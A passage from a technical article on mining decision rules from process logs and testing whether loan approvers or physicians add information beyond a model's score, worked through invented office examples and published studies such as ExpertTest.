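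*Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma, 2026) still builds decision tables from alignments, to forecast the remaining steps of unfinished cases. Each row takes its attribute values from the last event before the decision on which the log and the process model agree, and adds averages of the values from earlier events. Averages may help with forecasting but are unsuitable for model scores. If a scoring model first gave an application 540 and later, after a correction, 660, the average is 600, a score that no approver saw. With a cut-off of 620, using the average would turn a recommended approval into a recommended refusal.

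### What a test of approvers needs in addition

General-purpose decision mining treats the model score as one attribute among many, but an analyst testing whether approvers follow the score needs to know more about how it reached the approvers. The right-hand column of the table below continues the invented application.

| What to record | Why it matters | Application 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| The score as displayed | Recalculating it later may give a different number | 641 |
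| The version of the model | The same score can mean a different risk after an update | Version 3 |
| Whether and when the screen showed the score | An approver can't follow a score they haven't seen | Shown at 10:05, four minutes before the decision |
| The cut-off then in force | It determines the recommendation (R) | 620 |
| The approver's identity | Figures for an office can hide differences between its approvers | Approver 7 |
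| Who or what determined the decision | Software and fixed rules leave the approver no choice | The approver, with no fixed rule applying |

The table should record the score exactly as the approver saw it. If the screen rounds scores or replaces them with a colour, the analyst needs the rounded score or the colour, since an approver who sees only "green" can't tell a narrow pass from an easy one. This also limits the use of alignments. If an applicant changes the amount and the model fails to produce a new score, an alignment will set the score to null. But if the old score of 641 was still on the screen when the approver decided, 641 is the right value for this test.

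A record of whether the score was displayed lets the analyst separate approvers who could have followed it from those who couldn't, though it doesn't show that anyone read the score. Some systems reveal the score only when the approver clicks a button, and others only after the approver makes a provisional decision. For the second kind, the table should include both the provisional and final decisions, because a change between them would be far better evidence of the score's influence than the final decision alone.

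The approver's identity needs checking too. A user identifier may belong to software, and even a person's name may not show who made the decision if colleagues share a login or a supervisor confirms someone else's decisions. Identity matters because if one approver in an office of ten makes all the overrides and the other nine accept every recommendation, the office's agreement rate describes none of them well.

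### Cases to remove

The table must exclude applications that software decided. In the log that Bautista and colleagues analysed, the bank declined 3,429 of 13,087 applications (26%) as soon as they arrived. The researchers left these out of their study of the bank's workload because no employee had spent time on them.

The table may be much smaller than the full log. Only 3,254 of the log's 13,087 applications reached the stage at which the bank assessed the returned offer and documents. The bank approved 2,246 of these and declined 754. Another 158 were cancelled, possibly by the customer's choice, and 96 were still open. An analyst studying approvals and refusals at this stage would therefore have 3,000 rows. The bank also declined 2,290 applications after an initial follow-up, but those belong in a separate table because the people handling them had less information.

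Decisions dictated by fixed rules are harder to spot, because the log may show a person making them. For example, if a lender forbids loans to anyone under 18, an approver has to click "refuse" for a 17-year-old whatever the score. The case counts as agreement if the model recommends refusal and looks like an override if it recommends approval, even though the approver's judgement played no part in either result.

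The analyst should identify these cases from written policies and the dates they were in force, rather than assume that a rule explains any group that approvers always refuse. Approvers may refuse every self-employed applicant out of habit, and the full model should detect such habits. The analyst should also count the cases removed for each reason, so that others can check whether the removals changed the result.

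### Two invented offices

In this example, a lender has two offices, A and B. After these removals, each has 4,000 applications that approvers decided, with one decision per application. Both offices use the same version of a new model, in which a higher score means a greater risk, the reverse of the earlier example. The model recommends refusing applications that score 70 or more, of which each office has 800, and approving the other 3,200.

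The override totals do not distinguish Office A from Office B. In each office, approvers override 24 of the 800 recommended refusals and 40 of the 3,200 recommended approvals, so the agreement rate is 98.4%.

The lender also records when documents arrive. In 400 of each office's cases, a document arrived after the model had computed the score but before the approver decided. The model didn't compute a new score, so the approver could have known something that the score didn't reflect. Adding this attribute to the table gives the following counts:

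| Recommendation | Document arrived after scoring | Cases in each office | Overrides in Office A | Overrides in Office B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse (score of 70 or more) | Yes | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Refuse (score of 70 or more) | No | 720 | 6 | 22 |
| Approve (score below 70) | Yes | 320 | 30 | 4 |
| Approve (score below 70) | No | 2,880 | 10 | 36 |
| Total | | 4,000 | 64 | 64 |

In Office A, 48 of the 64 overrides fall on the 400 cases with a late document. In Office B, only 6 do. A tenth of the cases have a late document, so 6 is about what one would expect if overrides had nothing to do with late documents. A proper comparison needs a statistical test, which the analyst couldn't run without the document column.

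That column is reliable only if it excludes documents that arrived after the decision. Suppose the analyst forgets to exclude them, and every approved applicant later returns a signed contract, which the system also logs as a document. All 24 recommended refusals that Office B's approvers overrode would then have a late document, because all 24 applicants received loans. The column would mark 102 of the 800 recommended refusals, made up of the 80 genuine cases and 22 with only a contract. All 24 overrides would be among the 102. Office B's approvers would seem to base their overrides on new documents, when most of those documents were contracts that resulted from the overrides.

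## Mining the decision rule and writing it as a decision table

Once the table of decisions is ready, an algorithm can search it for the rule that best predicts the approvers' decisions. Decision mining usually uses decision trees because people can read them. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the score is 70 or more, until each group contains mostly approvals or mostly refusals. The approvers in Offices A and B treat late documents very differently, yet the usual method gives both offices the same rule of refusing cases that score 70 or more.

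### Growing the tree

At each step the algorithm looks for the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the decision. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. If p is the share of refusals in a group of cases, the group's entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if approvers decided every case in the group the same way and 1 if they refused exactly half. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the group before the split minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by their size.

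Each office refused 816 of its 4,000 applicants: 776 whom the model recommended refusing and 40 whom it recommended approving. A split at a score of 70 gives these figures:

| Group | Cases | Refusals | Share refused | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 4,000 | 816 | 20.4% | 0.730 |
| Score below 70 | 3,200 | 40 | 1.25% | 0.097 |
| Score of 70 or more | 800 | 776 | 97% | 0.194 |

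The average entropy after the split is 0.8 × 0.097 + 0.2 × 0.194 = 0.116 bits, so the gain is 0.730 − 0.116, or about 0.61 bits. Splitting on late documents first would gain only 0.0003 bits in Office A, because its approvers refused 23% of applicants with a late document and 20% of the others. Late documents led them to approve some applicants and refuse others, and the two effects largely cancel out.

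The algorithm finds the cut-off itself by sorting the scores, trying a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values and keeping the one with the largest gain. That threshold will be 70 if the overrides are scattered across the scores. If approvers had approved nearly everyone from 70 to 74, the algorithm would probably have chosen 75, which would show that they applied a cut-off of their own.

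C4.5, which is common in decision mining, divides the gain by a measure of how finely a question splits the cases, so that it doesn't favour an attribute with thousands of values, such as a customer number. CART, another common algorithm, typically uses Gini impurity instead, which is the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group had different decisions.

The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. It stops when all the decisions in a group are the same, when no question gains any information, or when a split would leave too few cases in a group. Among the 800 recommended refusals, asking about late documents gains 0.055 bits in Office A and less than 0.0001 in Office B, so the algorithm detects the difference between the offices at this stage.

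### Pruning it back

A tree that keeps splitting will eventually fit coincidences in the log, such as three refusals that all fell on a Tuesday. Pruning removes splits that are unlikely to improve predictions of new cases. It starts from the leaves, which are the groups of cases at the ends of the branches. Each leaf predicts the decision that most of its cases received.

If the tree keeps the 800 recommended refusals in Office A as a single leaf, it predicts "refuse" for all of them and is wrong for the 24 applicants whom approvers accepted. If it splits them by late documents, approvers refused 62 of the 80 applicants with a late document and 714 of the 720 without one. Both leaves still predict "refuse", and they are wrong in 18 + 6 = 24 cases. The split changes no predictions, so pruning removes it. Pruning also removes this split among the recommended approvals, because approvers accepted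 most applicants in both groups: 290 of the 320 with a late document and 2,870 of the 2,880 without one.

Another reason C4.5 removes the split is that it assumes a leaf will do somewhat worse on new cases than on its training cases, especially if the leaf is small. With the usual settings, it estimates about 28 errors for the single leaf and almost 30 for the pair.

Pruning of this kind can show approvers' discretion only where they override the recommendation more often than they follow it. In both offices, approvers follow the recommendation more often than they override it, whatever it is and whether or not a document arrived late, so both trees shrink to a single split on the score. This is reasonable for predicting decisions, because "refuse" is the best prediction for a recommended refusal in Office A even when a document arrived late. But an auditor wants to know that a late document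 raises the chance of approval in these cases from under 1% to 22.5%.

### Writing the tree as a decision table

Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule. The questions along the path are its conditions, joined by "and", and the leaf gives the decision. If several leaves predict "refuse", their rules together describe when approvers refuse.

A standard way to write such rules is Decision Model and Notation (DMN), which the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, introduced in 2015. Version 1.5 of the standard, OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024), works alongside diagrams of business processes, and OMG intends it to be readable by the people who run the business as well as the developers who automate its decisions. A decision table in DMN has a column for each input, a column for the result and a row for each rule. Both offices get this one, to which the last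 two columns add the counts behind each rule:

| Rule | Score | Decision | Cases | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 or more | Refuse | 800 | 24 |
| 2 | Below 70 | Approve | 3,200 | 40 |

A decision table also needs a hit policy, which settles what happens when a case matches more than one row. Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy* describes three policies that return a single result:

- Unique: only one row can match.
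- Any: several rows can match, but they must all give the same result.
- First: several rows can match, and the highest one in the table decides.

If a lender adds a row that refuses anyone under 18, a 17-year-old with a score of 40 matches both that row and the one that approves scores below 70. The Unique and Any hit policies don't allow this conflict. The First policy applies the first matching row, so it gives the right answer only if the age row comes before the approval row. Red Hat, a software company whose rule engine runs DMN tables, lists Unique as the default and notes that First tables aren't good practice because their meaning depends on row order. An auditor who quoted the approval row from such a table without the rows above it would misstate the policy.

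Each case in an ordinary decision tree ends in exactly one leaf, so rows taken from the tree never overlap and fit the Unique policy. The lack of overlap also makes the table look more definite than the decisions were. Without the counts, the offices' table would look the same if software had applied the cut-off with no exceptions.

A score-only table therefore doesn't show that approvers add nothing. Office A's approvers overrode the model in 48 of the 400 cases with a late document (12%) and in 16 of the other 3,600 (0.4%). They may have been changing their decisions after reading the documents, but the table has no row for that. The analyst should at least publish the number of exceptions to each rule, and preferably also keep the unpruned tree.

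### A score that feeds an approval

The other part of a DMN model is a diagram showing which inputs and earlier decisions each decision uses. Decisions are rectangles, inputs are rounded boxes, and arrows run from each input or decision to the decisions that use it. In the loan example, the amount and the applicant's income would have arrows to "Score", and "Score" would have an arrow to "Decide application". If approvers also studied the applicant's payslips, the payslips would need their own arrow to "Decide application". Asking whether the diagram needs a direct arrow like this is close to asking the question of sufficiency.

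Bazhenova (2018), in *Discovery of Decision Models Complementary to Process Models*, describes a method, first published in 2016, for mining the whole diagram. Her example is a simulated log of 200 loan applications. A bank records the amount, the monthly repayment and whether the customer has premium status, and then carries out a full check, a standard check or no check. An expert gives the application a risk level from 1 to 4, and the bank approves it if the level is 1 or 2. The method works roughly as follows:

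1. Treat every attribute as a possible decision. Grow a tree for it from attributes recorded earlier or in the same step, and accept it as a decision if the tree predicts its value correctly in every case.
2. If that fails and the attribute is a number, try adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing pairs of other numbers. This shows that the loan's duration is the amount divided by the monthly repayment.
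3. Draw an arrow wherever one decision's rule uses the result of another. The rule for risk uses the duration, and the rule for approval uses the risk.
4. See whether the outcome of an earlier branch, such as the type of check, can stand in for attributes that a later decision uses. If it can, draw an arrow between them.

In the resulting diagram, arrows lead from the duration to the risk level and from the risk level to the approval, much as a score feeds into an approver's decision. But the arrows show only what predicts what. The method drew one from the type of check to the risk level, although according to the simulation settings that Bazhenova lists, the risk level depended on the amount and the duration, not on the type of check. Similarly, if the duration equals the amount divided by the repayment, the amount also equals the duration times the repayment, so an expert has to decide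 which of them the bank calculated from the others.

Requiring perfect prediction would make the method wrongly treat the approvers' decision in Offices A and B as an input, because no tree can predict all 64 overrides from the score and late documents alone. Bazhenova allows analysts to set a lower threshold. At 98%, however, the score-only tree would already pass in both offices, so the algorithm would not search for what explains the remaining 1.6%.

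*Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data*, by Goossens, De Smedt and Vanthienen (2024), extends this kind of mining to logs in which one event can involve several objects. Their algorithm, IODDA, would suit a lender whose applicants have several loans each. In their main example, a publisher judges a book's quality from a reviewer's score and the number of books the author has published. It then decides whether to publish based on that quality and whether the book meets its requirements. A book of average quality that meets the requirements goes back for revision.

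IODDA first finds the attributes that each activity changes. For each of these attributes, it looks for earlier ones that correlate strongly enough with it and checks that they predict it well. It then repeats the search for the attributes it has just found. On an artificial log of 100 books, it recovered the rules for quality and publication. But it also drew an arrow straight from the reviewer's score to the publication decision, although in the simulated process that score affected publication only through quality. In one series of tests, the arrow appeared when the minimum correlation was set to 0.3 but not at 0.35, and above 0.35 the algorithm found no diagram.

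An auditor could easily misread a direct arrow from income to the decision as a sign that approvers assessed the file for themselves. If income affects the model's score and approvers follow the score, income will correlate with their decisions even if they never look at it. Goossens and colleagues write that DMN tables "do not aim to contain causal rules" and want experts to check what the algorithm finds.

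A missing arrow can mislead too. In the other test, on a shop's orders, the order value was the quantity times the product's price. IODDA found that the order value depended only on the quantity, because the log contained a single product whose price never changed. Similarly, if every applicant in a lender's log had a permanent job, no algorithm could discover from that log how approvers treat temporary workers.

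### Rules that leave room for discretion

An ordinary decision tree allows one decision for each combination of attributes. In *Decision Mining Revisited*, Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues argue that this is often unrealistic, because staff may know things that the log leaves out. One example uses a hospital's records of patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After blood tests, a patient could go to normal care, go to intensive care or not be admitted. An ordinary tree predicted normal care for patients with a lactate measurement and no admission for the others, so it never predicted intensive care, although some patients went there.

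Their solution is to let rules overlap. The algorithm grows a tree as usual, collects the cases that each leaf gets wrong and grows another tree from those. It then adds the new rules to the old ones as alternatives. In the hospital's rules, patients with a lactate measurement could go to normal care, but those who also had low blood pressure could go to intensive care instead. The rules no longer settle every case, and doctors may have used their judgement in the cases left open.

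Two measures describe how good such rules are. Fitness is the share of decisions that the rules allow:

fitness = 1 − (number of decisions that break the rules ÷ number of decisions)

Precision shows how tightly the rules describe what people did:

precision = Σ obs(e) ÷ Σ pos(e)

For each decision e, pos(e) is the number of branches the rules allow in that situation, and obs(e) is the number the log shows people took there. A rule that allows everything has perfect fitness but usually poor precision.

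Approvals are a hard case for this method because there are only two branches. All the mistakes in a "refuse" leaf are approvals, so the algorithm cannot separate them any further. If there are more than a set minimum, it allows approval throughout the leaf; otherwise it ignores them. Mannhardt and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a rule always true. With a minimum of 15, this happens in Offices A and B, where the pruned leaves contain 24 and 40 mistakes, so both offices' tables allow either decision at any score.

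If the analyst turns off pruning, the trees keep their splits on late documents and the result is more interesting. The figures below again use a minimum of 15 and assume that no two files are identical, so obs(e) is 1 for every decision.

| Rules | Office | Where either decision is allowed | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned, no overlap | A and B | Nowhere | 98.4% | 100% |
| Pruned, with overlap | A and B | Everywhere | 100% | 50% |
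| Unpruned, with overlap | A | Cases with a late document | 99.6% | 91% |
| Unpruned, with overlap | B | Cases without a late document | 99.85% | 53% |

The unpruned version describes Office A well. Its rules allow discretion in only 400 of the 4,000 cases, yet those cases include 48 of the 64 overrides. In Office B, the rules have to allow discretion in 3,600 cases to cover 58 overrides.

Office B's approvers overrode about 1.5% of cases with a late document and 1.6% of those without one, so it would be wrong to conclude that they use their judgement only when no new document has arrived. The group without late documents passed the minimum number of overrides only because it is nine times as large. When every branch has the same two outcomes, a minimum rate of overrides would be more informative than a minimum number.

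### Accurate rules that miss the point

The offices' shared table is 98.4% accurate, but that may not show what their approvers were doing. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021), in *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*, tested how far accuracy can be trusted. They compared an ordinary decision tree, which compares attributes only with fixed numbers, with two methods that can also relate one attribute to another, as in "the amount offered is at least the amount requested".

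They first simulated 2,000 workpieces from a factory. A workpiece passed if each of three measurements lay between the lower and upper limits in its technical drawing, which makes six conditions. The ordinary tree was 100% accurate, but by the researchers' count it recovered none of the six. Its thresholds were close to the limits in the drawing. For example, it required one measurement to lie between 19.5 and 80.5, when the drawing allowed 20 to 80. But the tree used fixed numbers instead of comparing each measurement with the drawing's limits, so if the next drawing allowed only 30 to 70, it would pass faulty workpieces. The researchers' own method, which adds a true-or-false column for each comparison between two attributes, recovered all six conditions.

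The same weakness matters when a lender changes its cut-off. Even if approvers follow both the old and the new cut-off exactly, an ordinary tree trained only on the score uses a single threshold, so some decisions will look like overrides. The analyst can avoid this by adding a column for the recommendation or for the difference between the score and the cut-off in force that day.

Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma also used the Dutch log of loan applications from 2016. The ordinary tree was 72% accurate, and its rule had 16 conditions, eight of them about the number of monthly repayments. They call the conditions meaningless. Another method was 70% accurate with the rule that an offer is accepted if the credit score differs from the monthly cost, which is true of almost any loan. By Bolt's count, 70% of the offers in this log are labelled "accepted", so if Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma used the same label,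 always guessing "accepted" would have been about as accurate.

This comparison has its own weaknesses. The researchers didn't know the true rule for the loans and assumed it would require an offer at least as large as the request. The outcome also seems to have been whether the customer accepted the loan's terms, so we can learn little from it about approvers. The ordinary tree used the "Selected" field, which marks the offer the customer signed. Even with this information from after the offer, the tree barely improved on guessing.

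A third log, of travel expenses, is the clearest example of how accuracy can mislead. An ordinary tree predicted with 100% accuracy whether employees had overspent, using the rule that the overspent amount was above 10.11. The researchers' method found that employees had overspent if their expenses exceeded the requested budget, which is a much better explanation but was only 83% accurate. A tree that predicts approvals from a contract number would likewise be accurate without explaining the decisions.

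Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma recommend treating mined rules as candidates and asking someone who knows the work to pick out the meaningful ones. They also warn that there may be no meaningful rule. For an approval step, a good start is to compare the mined threshold with the lender's written cut-off and ask approvers to explain a sample of the exceptions.

### Changing rules, other cases and rare decisions

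Newer methods deal with situations that a single tree, grown once from individual cases, handles badly, such as a rule that changes while the log is being collected. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2023), in *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis*, call this decision drift. In their example, a lender makes extensive checks on loans above 80,000 and later lowers the limit to 50,000. Their software monitors the rule's accuracy, how often cases take each branch and the data itself, and mines the rule again from recent cases when it detects a change. In a test of approvers, this could reveal that an office reviewed files carefully in the spring but had stopped by the autumn, whereas a table for the whole year would average the two periods.

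Another difficulty is that people sometimes decide a case by comparing it with others. *Discovery of Decision Synchronization Patterns from Event Logs*, by Kuijpers, Winter and Dijkman (2026), describes a method for finding rules of this kind in supply chains. In one simulated process, a worker left a job waiting if another job worth more than 1.5 times as much was about to arrive. The algorithm replayed the log and recorded, for every moment when a job could have started, whether it did. A decision tree trained on these records put the threshold at 1.497. The method has so far worked on artificial logs, but the same problem arises in lending. An approver who refuses a borderline applicant because the month's budget is nearly spent will seem inconsistent unless the table has a column for the remaining budget.

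Kuijpers and colleagues keep only rules from leaves with enough cases and a Gini impurity of at most 0.1, to rely on confident predictions. In Office A's unpruned tree, this filter would wrongly remove the two leaves with late documents. Their impurities are 0.35 and 0.17 because approvers didn't all decide those cases the same way.

Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma's 2026 forecasting method also mines rules at each decision point. It uses a set of many trees to make predictions and a single tree, with at most four levels of questions, to supply readable rules. To keep common decisions from dominating the single tree, the method gives rarer decisions more weight.

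With this arrangement, the rules may not match the predictions. On a log of travel expense claims, the predicted case met every condition of the relevant rule only 17% to 37% of the time, depending on the set-up, partly because the method also had to forecast the case's attributes. An auditor who uses a pair of models like this should check the readable rules against what approvers decided, not just against the stronger model's predictions.

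Weighting doesn't bring Office A's overrides into the table either, as long as the tree predicts approvals and refusals. Refusals are rarer than approvals, so each would count as much as 3.9 approvals. Among the recommended approvals with a late document, the 30 refusals would then count as much as 117 approvals, still far fewer than the 290 that approvers granted. Among the recommended refusals, most decisions are already refusals, and weighting makes that majority larger. The table stays the same because the weights depend on whether a decision is an approval or a refusal, not on whether it differs from the recommendation.

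The analyst can instead make the tree predict whether the approver overrode the model, weighting each of the 64 overrides as much as 61.5 agreements. The two offices then get different tables. Office A's table predicts an override if a document arrived after scoring. Office B's table predicts one if the score is 70 or more, because approvers there overrode 3% of recommended refusals and only 1.25% of recommended approvals. With this weighting, "override" means only that overrides are more common than average. A reader who took Office B's table literally would expect its approvers to accept every applicant the model recommended refusing, but they accepted only 24 of those 800 applicants.

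## Testing whether anything besides the score explains the decisions

Offices A and B have the same decision table and the same agreement rate, but late documents seem to affect decisions only in Office A. To test this, an auditor first measures how well the score alone predicts the decisions and then checks whether the recorded case data improve the predictions. If they don't, approvers may still have used information that isn't in the log. Later outcomes can sometimes reveal this.

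### What the recommendation predicts by itself

Predicting that approvers always follow the recommendation is correct for 3,936 of the 4,000 decisions in each office (98.4%), while always predicting "approve" is correct for 3,184 (79.6%). The auditor should report both figures, because a high agreement rate is weak evidence that approvers follow the scores at a lender that approves almost everyone.

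Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, allows for matches that happen by chance. As *Beyond kappa* explains, chance here means that the two raters' judgements are unrelated. The model recommends refusing 20% of applicants and the approvers refuse 20.4%, so unrelated decisions would match in 0.2 × 0.204 + 0.8 × 0.796 = 67.8% of cases. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement goes from there towards 100%:

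κ = (0.984 − 0.678) ÷ (1 − 0.678) = 0.95

Kappa can be much lower at the same agreement rate if one decision dominates, a problem that *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* calls the kappa paradox. Suppose that in a third office the model recommends refusing only 80 of 4,000 applicants. Approvers override 32 of these recommendations and 32 of the other 3,920. The agreement rate is still 98.4%, but kappa is 0.59. The lower kappa is useful to an auditor here because it reflects the 40% of recommended refusals that approvers overturned, which the high agreement rate obscures.

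When kappa is used to test for deference, it can be too high, because approvers who never see a score will still often match it. They work from the same applications as the model. If they matched the recommendation in 90% of cases and refused about as many applicants as before, kappa would be 0.69 without any deference. Critics usually make the opposite complaint, that kappa is too low. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, two raters may agree on most cases because both judge them correctly, and kappa doesn't account for this expertise.

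A third measure uses the entropy figures from the decision tree. Knowing the recommendation R lowers the uncertainty about the decision D from 0.73 bits to 0.12, a reduction of about 84%. This measures how well R predicts D, not how often they agree. If approvers did the opposite of every recommendation, R would still remove 100% of the uncertainty.

These figures are the same for Office A and Office B because their override counts are the same. An auditor needs the rest of the case data to tell the offices apart.

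### The score-only model against the full model

The auditor fits the score-only model and the full model to the same cases, then compares their predictions on cases not used for fitting. One way is to divide the 4,000 cases into five parts, fit the models to four, predict the fifth, and rotate until every case has a prediction. If an applicant appears more than once, all of that person's cases should go in the same part. Otherwise the full model may predict well because its additional inputs identify an applicant whose other cases were used to fit it.

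The score-only model needs to be fitted as carefully as the full one. Approvers' decisions change abruptly at a score of 70, so a model that fits a smooth curve to the scores will predict badly on either side of that cut-off. The full model could then look better only because some attribute helps show which side a case is on. Giving both models the recommendation as well as the score is safer. The recommendation adds no information beyond the score and the cut-off in force.

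Accuracy is a poor way to compare the two models. Late documents don't change the best guess for any group of cases in Office A, so both models are right 98.4% of the time. Log loss is better because it uses the predicted probabilities. The auditor calculates −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the approver's actual decision in each case, then averages the results across all cases. If a model gives a refusal a probability of 97%, its loss is 0.04 bits if the approver refuses and 5.06 bits if the approver approves.

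The table gives each model's log loss on new cases, assuming that the model has learned the override rates exactly and that the new cases have the same rates. The only attribute the full model adds is whether a document arrived after scoring.

| Office | Accuracy of either model | Log loss, score-only model (bits) | Log loss, full model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.4% | 0.116 | 0.088 |
| B | 98.4% | 0.116 | 0.116 |

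Office A's improvement comes from cases like an approver overriding a recommended refusal after a late document. The score-only model gives that approval a probability of 3%, a loss of 5.06 bits, while the full model gives it 22.5%, a loss of 2.15 bits. In Office B, a full model fitted to real data would probably do slightly worse than the score-only model, because it would fit small chance differences between the groups.

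An improvement of 0.029 bits is about a quarter of the uncertainty that remains after the score is known, but only 4% of the uncertainty before it is known. A lender that wanted to show independent judgement could quote the larger figure and a critic the smaller, so the auditor should fix both the measure and the threshold in advance.

Log loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a decision that occurs even once in the new cases. A simple model may give zero probability to overrides at scores below 30 if the cases used to fit it contain none. Most software avoids this by keeping probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, and the auditor should check that both models use the same limits.

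A difference between the two models could also be due to chance. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) suggest a similar comparison for the related question of whether human forecasts improve predictions of an outcome. They note that most learning algorithms don't supply an easily interpreted p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. An auditor can get a p-value by shuffling the data.

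### Shuffling decisions within score bands

Sufficiency, in its exact form, is a claim of conditional independence: once S is known, X doesn't help to predict D. If that is true, then among cases with the same score it is a matter of chance which ones the approvers overrode. The auditor can imitate this chance by shuffling decisions between cases with similar scores, a method that statisticians call a local permutation test:

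1. Sort the cases into bands of similar scores, with no band crossing the cut-off.
2. Choose a number that would be large if X mattered, such as the count of overrides among cases with a late document.
3. Shuffle the decisions at random among the cases in each band and calculate the number again.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, in which the number is at least as large as in the real data.

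Shuffling keeps the number of overrides in each band but breaks any link between overrides and the documents. With two bands, scores below 70 and scores of 70 or more, shuffles put an average of about 6.4 of the 64 overrides on cases with a late document, and rarely more than 12.

Office A has 48 such overrides (12% of the cases with a late document, against 0.4% of the others). None of 9,999 shuffles would produce a number close to 48, so the p-value would be 0.0001, the smallest possible with that many shuffles. Office B has 6 such overrides (1.5% against 1.6%). About 63% of shuffles would produce at least 6, so there is no evidence in Office B's data that late documents led to more overrides.

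A real test needs narrower score bands than the two in this example. Suppose approvers ignore late documents but hesitate over scores near 70, so they override more often there. Suppose also that the lender asks borderline applicants for extra documents. Within the band from 70 upwards, overrides and late documents would both cluster just above 70, and the test would wrongly show a link between them.

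Narrower bands reduce this problem. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that a larger sample can make false positives more likely unless the bands get narrower, because a small leftover link becomes easier to detect. But narrow bands contain few cases, and a band in which approvers made the same decision every time contributes nothing to the test. If the model gives whole-number scores, the auditor can make a band for each score, so the test no longer treats different scores as alike.

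In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) study bands that adapt to the data so that each holds the same number of cases. They find that even tests with only two cases per band can detect dependence almost as well as the best possible test, up to a constant factor, if the relationships change smoothly with the conditioning variable. For approvers, pairs would waste data because a pair is informative only if it contains exactly one override. That means 64 overrides can yield at most 64 informative pairs, and the two cases in many of those would match on documents anyway.

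When scores are continuous, no two cases share exactly the same score, so the auditor has to assume that approvers treat nearly equal scores nearly alike. Chen and colleagues describe a result by Shah and Peters that makes some such assumption unavoidable: a test that limits false positives for every possible continuous distribution can't detect any real dependence better than chance. The assumption fails at the cut-off, where scores of 69 and 70 produce opposite recommendations. If the lender moved the cut-off during the year, each period needs its own bands.

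Differences between approvers can also distort the pooled test. If one approver in Office A handled most of the late documents and overrode the model more often than colleagues on every kind of case, the test would wrongly attribute those extra overrides to the late documents. Shuffling decisions only between cases that the same approver decided removes this problem but makes the groups smaller.

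Real logs have dozens of attributes. An auditor who tests 40 of them separately at the 5% level should expect about two false positives even if none matters. The auditor can instead use the log loss to test them together. After each shuffle, the auditor refits both models and records how much lower the log loss is for the full model than for the score-only model. If the improvement on the unshuffled data is larger than nearly all the improvements on the shuffled data, something in X helps to predict the decisions. The auditor can then look for the attribute responsible.

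Office A therefore fails the sufficiency test, which rules out one version of the complaint that its approvers merely follow the score but doesn't show that their judgement is good. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision making, describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from algorithmic advice in sentencing. A log from those courts would fail the same test, but an auditor would hardly take the influence of race as evidence of careful review.

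### Overrides that nothing in the log explains

Office B's result is harder to interpret. Its approvers may act on unrecorded information, such as phone calls, which makes their overrides look random in the log. Or the overrides may really be random, for instance because approvers sometimes click the wrong button. The full model would be no better than the score-only model in either case, or if X had a real effect too small to detect in 4,000 cases.

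Later outcomes can help separate knowledge from noise. If a phone call gave an approver useful information about whether an applicant would repay, applicants with the same score but different decisions should repay at different rates. Wrong clicks are unrelated to repayment. The auditor can therefore test the noise claim by checking whether the decision (D) helps predict repayment (Y) once the score (S) is known.

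### ExpertTest

Alur and colleagues developed a method for this called ExpertTest. They treat the human decision as a forecast of the outcome and compare cases that would look the same to an algorithm. The method has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical inputs, or with inputs as close as possible, using each case only once.
2. Count the errors in the real decisions, given what happened later.
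3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times. The p-value is roughly the share of the swapped datasets that have fewer errors than the real one, with ties settled at random.

A physician sees two emergency patients with the same recorded inputs, admits the one who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the one who recovers. Swapping the decisions would have made both wrong. If the physician knew nothing relevant beyond the inputs, the swapped decisions would have been equally likely. Getting one such pair right could be luck, but a physician who gets most of them right probably has additional information.

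Most pairs don't affect the result. If the physician made the same decision about both patients, swapping the decisions changes nothing, and if both patients had the same outcome, the number of errors stays the same. If the patients differ in both decision and outcome, a swap creates or removes one error of each kind, a needless admission and a wrong discharge. The result therefore doesn't depend on which kind of error is worse.

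### Physicians in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the method to 3,617 patients who arrived with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at one of three US hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score for such patients. It combines eight measurements and symptoms, such as blood pressure and fainting, and uses the patient's sex to interpret one of them. These nine inputs produce a whole number from 0 to 23, with higher numbers meaning greater risk.

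The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was discharged and readmitted within 30 days. They then paired patients on the nine inputs and made 1,000 swapped datasets for each number of pairs.

| Pairs of patients | Pairs where a swap would add errors | Pairs where a swap would remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
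| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Only six of the 100 pairs of patients count toward the first p-value, and the physicians got five of them right. If each pair were a fair coin toss, the probability of getting all six right would be 1/64, and the probability of getting exactly five right would be 6/64. Adding half of the second probability to the first, because ties go either way, gives the p-value of 4/64, or 0.0625. Even the largest version of the test rests on only 70 pairs.

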